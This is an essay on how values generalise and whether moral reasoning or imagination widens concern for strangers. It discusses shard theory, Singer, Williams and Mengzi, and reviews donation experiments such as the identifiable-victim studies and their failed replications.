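Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would never confuse what it values for its own sake with what it values as a means. People do confuse the two, because they keep learning values all their lives by the same process that gave them their first ones. The more often they reason about large groups, the more they come to value those groups' welfare for its own sake.

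*Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018) describes a similar change in how people think about food. People can reason about nutrition explicitly, by counting calories and nutrients, but they also come to think of some foods as inherently healthy, and may end up insisting on organic food even when it has no measurable benefit.

Shard theory can explain why Irene might change too. If residents thank her for years of work on the town's behalf, the rewards should strengthen a shard concerned with the town. She may then keep working for the town after Alice and Bob move away.

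But this drift extends Irene's concern only to the means she used. She helped Alice and Bob by helping the town, so she may come to love the town but not care about the next one. Ngo points out that an agent can store a strategy and forget to update it, and that the stored strategy may be more complicated than the original value and apply to fewer situations. If Irene had helped Alice and Bob mainly by keeping the local hospital open, she might go on defending it even after its patients would be better off elsewhere.

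Ngo and Ruthenis both accept that means sometimes turn into ends. Ngo thinks values become more general mainly because people need them to be well defined, while Ruthenis puts more weight on planning at higher levels. Neither offers measurements, but researchers could test their explanations by comparing people in two kinds of work. An immigration judge decides borderline cases about who belongs to a country, one person at a time. A planner for a national food programme deals with millions of people and rarely has to decide who counts. Ngo's explanation implies that the judge's concern would widen more, while Ruthenis's implies that the planner's would. Researchers would need to know how widely both cared before they took their jobs.

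### One history, several general values

In an earlier essay, *Value Formation*, Ruthenis took nearly the opposite view. He argued that once an agent finds the general value behind several specific ones, it stops caring about the specific ones. For example, a woman who has always been averse to killing decides that what she really dislikes is people dying, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer. If Irene had replaced her care for Alice and Bob with care for people in general in this way, she would choose Policy A even after careful thought.

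The essay also gives reasons to doubt that she would arrive at "people". An agent can validly generalise the same shards in several ways, and the result can depend on the order in which it combines them. Ruthenis imagines someone who likes looking at spiders and reading about them but is afraid to be near them. In a country with few spiders, this person notices only the first two reactions and concludes they like spiders. After moving somewhere with many, they may decide they like spiders only from a distance. If they had felt all three reactions from the start, they might have concluded that spiders are quite interesting but unnerving.

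The same could happen with concern for people. Suppose two sisters grow up apart. Both tend to comfort anyone who is crying, enjoy hearing about foreign lives, and feel uneasy among people who speak another language. One grows up in a village that foreigners never visit and decides that she cares about all people. When she later moves to a port city, she treats her unease as a quirk to overcome. The other grows up in the port, feels the unease every day, and decides that she wishes everyone well but should look after her own people. Both conclusions fit the tendencies they started with, so we can't say that only one sister has discovered her true values.

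Ruthenis thinks people can partly undo the effect of order by returning to their original urges and recombining them. But he also thinks some tendencies interfere with this process, for instance by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. This would give them an advantage over tendencies that can't interfere. If love for friends can block threatening lines of thought and a mild concern for strangers can't, the general value may favour friends from the beginning.

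Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources in general might come to value only money after further training where money is the only resource. Similarly, a person who cares about friendships in general may come to care mainly about a few particular friends. Ngo thinks simplicity can cause this too. If an agent merges all its values except one, the remaining value will look disproportionately complicated, and the agent may drop it.

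Ruthenis adds that an agent may drop a value that its other values always outvote, because doing so saves effort and changes none of its choices. If Marta came to believe that her concern for refugees would always be outvoted, she might let it go. She would notice no difference until a refugee needed something she could easily give, when her old concern would have been enough to make her help.

### Why simplify at all?

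Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, questioned whether an agent has to resolve vague or conflicting values. He pointed out that people often follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the moment. He also disagreed with Ngo's suggestion that concern for others grows out of concern for oneself. He thinks adults teach children to care about others and social rewards and punishments later reinforce the lesson, much as shard theory would predict. But he finds systematization more plausible as an explanation of how concern spreads beyond family, tribe and community.

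He gave several reasons why people might simplify their values. People have to put their values into words to reason about them explicitly, and they can handle only so much complexity in that form. Moral philosophers may gain status by inventing theories that are simple and fit many intuitions. Other people may want to show that they hold the values their community approves of, which is easier when those values are simple. People may also carry over a liking for simplicity from their beliefs about the world, where it works very well.

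These explanations lead to different predictions about parochial concern. "Family first" is as easy to display as "everyone counts equally", so people who simplify to win approval should become impartial only where their community admires impartiality. A liking for simplicity carried over from science doesn't depend on approval, though people who have it could still settle on the community rule. Another commenter doubted that these simple values replace the old ones. In his experience, many self-described strict utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal side that conflicts with the rest of them.

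### Giving reasons to others

Many philosophers would say that we have good reason to widen our concern, whether or not doing so makes our values simpler. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, traces this reason to the need to justify ourselves to others. Early humans inherited a readiness to help relatives and those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they could also ask each other to justify what they had done.

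Suppose a woman takes nuts that other members of her tribe have gathered, but lets nobody take hers. She can't persuade the tribe to accept this by saying that it benefits her. She might say that her skill as a warrior entitles her to more, but then an equally skilled warrior should get as many, and she should get fewer when her skill declines. Singer argues that ethical reasons must be disinterested in this sense, and that the only rational basis for them is to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

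Singer tests the principle of equal consideration against rivals such as "everyone should pursue their own interests" and "never lie, whatever the consequences". If people defend a rival by its good effects on everyone, they are relying on equal consideration. If they simply prefer it, their preference counts as one among many. If they claim it is true independently of anyone's interests, Singer asks what such a truth could be and how we could know it, and thinks nobody has given a plausible answer.

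A tribe could accept all this among its own members and still plunder its neighbours. Singer quotes a Greek tombstone that praises a man for killing seven enemies and for bringing sorrow to nobody on earth. He responds by comparing reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't choose in advance where to get off. Once they accept that "it benefits my village" doesn't justify an action within their society, they will find it hard to maintain that "it benefits my society" justifies an action against outsiders. He extends the argument to all beings that can feel pleasure or pain, including most animals.

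This argument works against someone who claims a privilege for her own society alone. It is weaker against someone who thinks every society may favour its own members, because she grants others what she claims for herself. Singer notes that ethical systems everywhere recognise special obligations to relatives and neighbours, and he accepts these as long as each person's obligations count as no more important than anyone else's. To reject her view that every society may favour its own, he would have to argue that this has bad effects for people overall. She could reply that this already assumes everyone's interests count equally. His treatment of preferences has the same weakness, since a mother who loves her son more than other children needn't regard that love as just one preference to be weighed equally with everyone else's.

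Singer's argument would move a shard-based agent only if the agent had a shard for giving reasons others can accept. That shard would have to respond to outsiders' objections and be strong enough to compete with the agent's attachments. A child might develop a shard for giving such reasons if adults often asked her to explain herself and praised her for fair answers. But if only her own community asked, as might happen to the girl in the divided town, she could become scrupulously fair to its members and still ignore everyone else. One reader of *Value systematization* cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that educated Westerners are especially inclined to demand justifications, so this shard may be stronger in some cultures than others. Singer also limits his conclusion to the morality that a group could rationally choose, and treats what is rational for each individual as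 a separate question.

### Partiality without a further reason

The philosopher Bernard Williams had already challenged this demand for reasons in 1976. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of them his wife. Williams thought that "she's my wife" is reason enough to save her. If the man also needs to reason that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Williams believed that without such deep attachments, people's lives would not have enough substance for anything to matter to them, including impartial morality.

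To act as Williams describes, a shard-based agent must care about a particular person for that person's own sake, and the shard behind that care must survive reflection without support from a broader value. Shard theory can explain the first part quite easily, if it is right that people can come to care about a friend for the friend's own sake. The husband could then act directly from care for his wife, without a rule about wives.

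But this explains only why he would save her. We can conclude that he needs no further justification only if we also assume that values can be justified without a defence that other people would accept. If every value that survives reflection were justified in this way, the girl from the divided town could also favour her community without giving a reason. Williams's example is persuasive partly because almost everyone approves of the husband's love. Far fewer people would approve of a man whose only reason for choosing whom to save was "she's of my race".

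An essayist in The New York Review of Books sets out one possible response, that Singer's principle is correct and we resist its larger demands out of self-interest. Self-interest may explain why someone would rather buy a new car, but it is a less convincing explanation for Marta, who spends the money on her son's piano lessons, or for the husband, because both put someone else first.

An agent could also have both kinds of shard. Suppose the husband saves his wife without stopping to think, and the family of the person who died later asks him why. If he also cares about giving reasons that others can accept, he might tell them that anyone may save their own partner first. They could accept this principle, since it would let them do the same, but it wouldn't commit him to giving strangers the same weight as his wife.

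## Whether reasoning and imagination widen concern in practice

Singer's argument could be sound without making anyone who hears it less partial. Psychologists have tested whether reasoning and imagination change what people do for strangers, mostly by asking participants to donate money.

Suppose a woman reads about a child abroad who is going blind from an infection. She might reason from the principle that equal suffering matters equally and conclude that she should pay for his treatment. Or she might picture him rubbing his eyes and feel some of what she would feel if he were in front of her. According to shard theory, thoughts can activate a shard just as sights can, so a vivid mental picture could supply some of the cues that his presence would. The principle supplies none of those cues, so it motivates her only if she has another shard that responds to something like fairness.

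Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, takes a third possibility from Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. She could notice that the boy resembles a child she already cares about, and extend her concern to him. Mengzi's own example is King Xuan, a brutal ruler who saw an ox on its way to be sacrificed. He couldn't bear its frightened look, so he ordered that a sheep he hadn't seen be killed instead. Mengzi told him that anyone who can feel for an ox can care for his people by extending the same kindness to them.

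Schwitzgebel contrasts extending concern to others with putting oneself in their place. Extension starts from what I already want for someone close to me, while putting myself in another's place starts from what I would want for myself. He thinks extension is easier, because a distant child is more like my own child than like me. Imagining myself in someone's place can also mislead me. If I love cherry pie and you hate it, asking what I would want at your party would lead me to choose a dessert you hate.

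Concern can widen without becoming impartial. Confucians think it right to love family more than neighbours and neighbours more than strangers, and Mengzi wanted the king to care about his people, but not as much as he cared about his own parents.

### The same donation for different reasons

In the three-cue illustration, an absent person of an unfamiliar kind scores 0.2, so the agent does not help if the burden of helping is 0.4. The table, again using invented numbers, shows how each kind of thinking might change that. Picturing the person vividly adds half the weight for presence, noticing a resemblance adds the full weight for familiar kind, and applying a principle activates a separate fairness-shard.

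| What the agent does | Child-shard | Fairness-shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only learns of the need | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pictures the child vividly | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Notices a resemblance to familiar children | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reasons from a principle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent helps in the last three cases. An observer who saw only the donation couldn't tell them apart, but the agent's later behaviour would differ. Once the picture faded, the agent would be back at 0.2. If it kept seeing distant children as like familiar ones, its concern would have widened. If it relied on the principle, it would be following a new rule without caring more about the child, and it would stop helping whenever it forgot the rule.

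Loewenstein and Small's model in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man* covers most of these cases. They think helping comes from an interaction between sympathy, which is caring but irrational, and deliberation, which is rational but uncaring. A passer-by who feels sympathy for a beggar may give at once, or may first think up reasons why the beggar deserves it. Someone who feels no sympathy may still give to a charity after concluding that it is worth supporting. Deliberation can also produce sympathy. For example, a person who is unmoved by dysentery in Africa but convinced that it matters might imagine their own child with a debilitating, easily curable illness.

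Each of these processes can also make people less likely to help. People who realise they can't help a victim, or that helping would demand too much of them, may persuade themselves that the victim deserves to suffer.

Loewenstein and Small compare deliberation without sympathy to a disconnected computer, but in their model people can still give after deliberating without sympathy. Shard theory can reconcile these claims if such people have a shard for acting fairly or keeping to their principles.

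### When thinking lowers giving

The best-known experiments on this subject suggest that deliberation makes people less generous. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people $5 in one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, and gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some letters pictured and described one little girl, and others gave statistics about hunger in Africa. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

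| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, shrinking the gap from $1.66 to 10 cents, but nearly all of the change came from people giving less to the girl. Schwitzgebel warns in a note about Mengzi that someone who only wants to treat near and distant cases alike can do so by caring less about the near ones. Soares had the same worry about someone who notices that they could drop a bomb on people they could never kill one by one.

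Small and colleagues considered whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving the girl too much. They tested two wordings on another 99 people. Half read that people react more to individuals, and half that people react less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 159 people, the girl's picture and story raised $2.38 on average, the statistics $1.14, and both together only $1.43. In the last experiment, 165 people answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings before reading the letter. Those asked about their feelings gave the girl $2.34 on average, while averages in the other three conditions ranged from $1.19 to $1.54.

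In the first experiment, the lesson had no detectable effect on how upset or sympathetic participants said they felt. They may have learned to disregard their sympathy without losing it, adopting a new rule while their concern stayed the same. Small and colleagues also found that feelings predicted donations best among people who read about the girl without the lesson. But each group had only about 30 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

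None of these experiments gave participants a reason to help the statistical victims. The lesson taught participants about an inconsistency but not how to resolve it, and the arithmetic problems had nothing to do with ethics. Small and colleagues suggest that deliberation could increase generosity where people initially feel little sympathy, for example towards victims of another nationality or race. In an experiment they describe, participants decided whether people with AIDS should get subsidised treatment. When distracted by a second task, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to subsidise patients whom they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals treated all the patients equally, while conservatives still favoured the blameless ones. Thinking seems to have helped the blamed patients only when the participant already had a value that favoured them. Liberals'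 equal treatment disappeared under distraction, as we would expect if they were applying a principle on top of a reaction they shared with conservatives.

### A replication that found no effect

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the first and third experiments with a much larger sample. They found no sign that people give more to an identified victim, and so no sign of the bias that the lesson was meant to correct. In the original first experiment, the difference between a letter about one girl and a letter of statistics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in donations, leaving aside variation due to the lesson. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the figure in the replication was zero, with a margin of error reaching only 0.3 per cent.

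The replication asked people about hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants gave away dollars they had in their hands. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that people often don't do what they say they would, including when they donate. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed earlier studies with a statistical method that corrects for unpublished results, and concluded that the published evidence overstated the effect. This reanalysis adds less evidence than the replication because, as Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* explains, the method can pull its estimates towards zero even when an effect is real.

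Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different experiment with 2,003 Americans. They also found no special generosity towards a single identified victim, but their participants did show a familiarity bias, favouring victims from their own group. Participants only read about the victims, so the study is weak evidence about how people would treat the child in the pond, but it does suggest that a photograph and a name are poor substitutes for seeing the victim in person.

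It is safer not to conclude that thinking about victims makes people callous until someone repeats the original study with real money and a large sample.

### Arguments that raise donations

Lindauer and colleagues compared an argument that drew on Singer's pond example and on evolution with an emotional appeal that used a picture of one child. Both raised donations, with no significant difference between them. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, combining the two did not work significantly better than using either alone.

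Schwitzgebel and three collaborators then held a contest for arguments that would persuade people to give. They asked contestants to keep emotion to a minimum and to leave out stories and particular people. About 9,000 online participants each read one of the ninety entries and could donate some of a surprise $10 bonus. In this phase, the most successful entry took most of its text from Lindauer and colleagues' argument.

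In an earlier phase, with twenty of the entries, the winner was a short argument by Lindauer and Singer about trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children. They wrote that $25 can prevent a case, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They argued that the suffering of a poor child abroad must matter more than a thousandth as much as that of one's own child.

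This argument doesn't require anyone to become less partial. A father who would pay $25,000 to help his own child, and who gives a child abroad one five-hundredth of the weight, should be willing to pay $50 to help the child abroad, so a $25 treatment is worth it to him. The argument may have worked because people saw what followed from the concern they already had, which would be useful but would not mean that their concern had widened.

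Schwitzgebel used the contest to compare perspective-taking with extension. The eight entries that asked readers to take someone else's perspective, or to imagine not knowing who they would be, raised $3.29 on average, against $3.43 for the rest. The six that used extension raised $3.86, against $3.38 for the rest, about 14 per cent more. The first difference could easily be due to chance. The second is statistically significant, but a coder picked out the six entries only after the experiment. The significance test also treats the thousands of participants as the sample, although only six entries used extension, so one or two well-written entries could account for the difference.

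Other researchers have had more success with a specific exercise. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked people what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected by a decision they would be. In seven experiments with 6,261 participants, those who had answered this question were more likely to choose whatever did the most good overall. In one experiment, they chose which of two real charities should receive a donation. The contest measured how much people gave, whereas these participants decided where money should go, and the veil may help more with that decision. Participants chose right after the exercise and about the same dilemma, so this could be a short-lived effect of how they had framed it.

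In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) found a change in behaviour that lasted beyond the experiment itself. They assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy courses to read and discuss an article about either eating meat or giving to charity, and obtained food receipts for some of them. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the other group it stayed at 52. Students who had discussed meat were also more likely to agree that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, at 43 per cent compared with 29. A new rule would explain these results at least as well as a new feeling for animals, because someone who decides that a purchase is wrong can avoid it without caring more about the animal.

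Schwitzgebel still finds it unclear how much abstract philosophy changes behaviour, citing evidence that ethics professors behave about as well as other professors on a wide range of measures. This evidence doesn't contradict the teaching study, since people may act on an argument when they first hear it and later find reasons to exempt themselves, which ethics professors have had plenty of time to do.

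### How much imagination can supply

To widen concern, imagining a person has to have some of the effect of seeing them. Loewenstein and Small describe versions of Milgram's obedience experiment that suggest how large that effect is. When the apparent victim of the shocks was in another room and only pounded on the wall, 34 per cent of participants refused to continue. When participants could also hear him protest, 37.5 per cent refused. The figure rose to 60 per cent when he sat in the same room, and to 70 per cent when they had to hold his arm on the shock plate.

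The kind of person and the supposed shocks stayed the same, so this comes close to the test of distance bias that the contact studies couldn't provide. It supports Pope and Turner's claim that sensory presence matters. But refusing to hurt someone isn't the same as helping them, and Loewenstein and Small note that participants in the same room may also have felt more responsible or feared reprisals. A real voice through a wall made little difference, so an imagined voice might make even less.

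A victim may also move people without being vivid. In an earlier experiment by Small and Loewenstein, some participants could share $10 with another participant who had lost theirs. They drew the recipient's number either just before or just after deciding how much to give. Those who drew it before gave more, even though the number told them nothing about the recipient. Pope and Turner could say that a particular person is a cue in its own right, but a number doesn't show a face, so picturing faces can't fully explain the effect. This experiment needs repeating too, given the failed replications of related work.

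Imagining other people's needs is least reliable when people start from how they themselves feel. Loewenstein and Small describe a study in which people at a gym predicted whether lost hikers would suffer more from hunger or from thirst. Those who were thirsty from exercising were more likely to say thirst. A comfortable person who imagines being a refugee may instead underestimate needs they don't currently feel.

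The sympathy that imagination produces may not last either. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* concludes that attention helps produce sympathy, so we should expect sympathy to weaken when people think about something else. Loewenstein and Small add that people get used to suffering, and may react far less to it even the second time. If so, someone who pictures famine victims every month to keep up their sympathy would have to find new ways to picture them.

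Small and Simonsohn also report a result that looks more like an extension of concern. They randomly paired participants, encouraged each pair to become friendly, and then made some of the new friends give up $10. Participants whose friend had lost money were more generous to a third participant who had suffered the same loss, but not to a scholarship fund. These participants seem to have extended concern from a friend to a stranger in the same situation, without anyone arguing that the two cases were alike. This is a modest sign of wider concern, though the researchers measured it within a single session.

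### People who already help strangers

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, surveyed two groups who had already done a great deal for strangers: 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. They compared both groups with 176 members of the public. The effective altruists reported giving 15.5 per cent of their income to charity and the organ donors 10.5 per cent, both more than the public.

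The effective altruists did better than the public on most tests of reasoning, while the organ donors scored higher on most measures of empathy. Both groups were more willing than the public to favour effective help for strangers over less effective help for people close to them. In all three groups, more empathetic people agreed more strongly that help should not depend on closeness. Effective altruists and organ donors who scored higher on either empathy or reasoning chose effective charities more often. Among the public, good reasoners put more emphasis on effectiveness only if they were also high in empathy.

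Law and colleagues conclude that empathy and reasoning work together and that critics are wrong to treat empathy as a source of bias. Their results do make it hard to argue that empathetic people are generally less impartial. The results also fit Loewenstein and Small's view that sympathy supplies the motive to help and deliberation directs it. They are consistent, too, with the finding that better reasoners among both the effective altruists and the public gave away a smaller share of their income. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may influence where people give more than it influences how much they give.

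But a survey taken at one time can't show that empathy or reasoning widened anyone's concern. Donating a kidney and meeting grateful patients might increase a person's empathy, as shard theory would predict. The researchers recruited effective altruists partly through the movement's own channels, including Singer's social media account, and asked them how far they agreed with some of its principles. They also ran 21 analyses of empathy and reasoning, then repeated them to look for interactions between the two, so a few of the findings are probably due to chance.

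### Minutes of thought and years of it

Most of these experiments gave people a few minutes with a text or an exercise and then recorded one choice. A rule that someone adopts in those minutes might become a concern if they keep acting on it. Schwitzgebel lists learning by doing among the ways people come to care, and a shard theorist would add that someone who gives on principle and receives grateful letters is being rewarded for helping people they never see. To test this, researchers would have to follow participants for years and compare those who heard from the people they helped with those who gave as much but heard nothing.

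People in these experiments also weren't offered a way to change what they cared about, like the meditation course that the mother turned down, so the results don't show which of their new judgements they would have wanted to make permanent. This hardly matters for someone who gave the girl only a dollar after reading the lesson, because another child's picture might move them next week. But an agent able to rewrite its own values might make its new judgement permanent that afternoon and never be moved by such a picture again.
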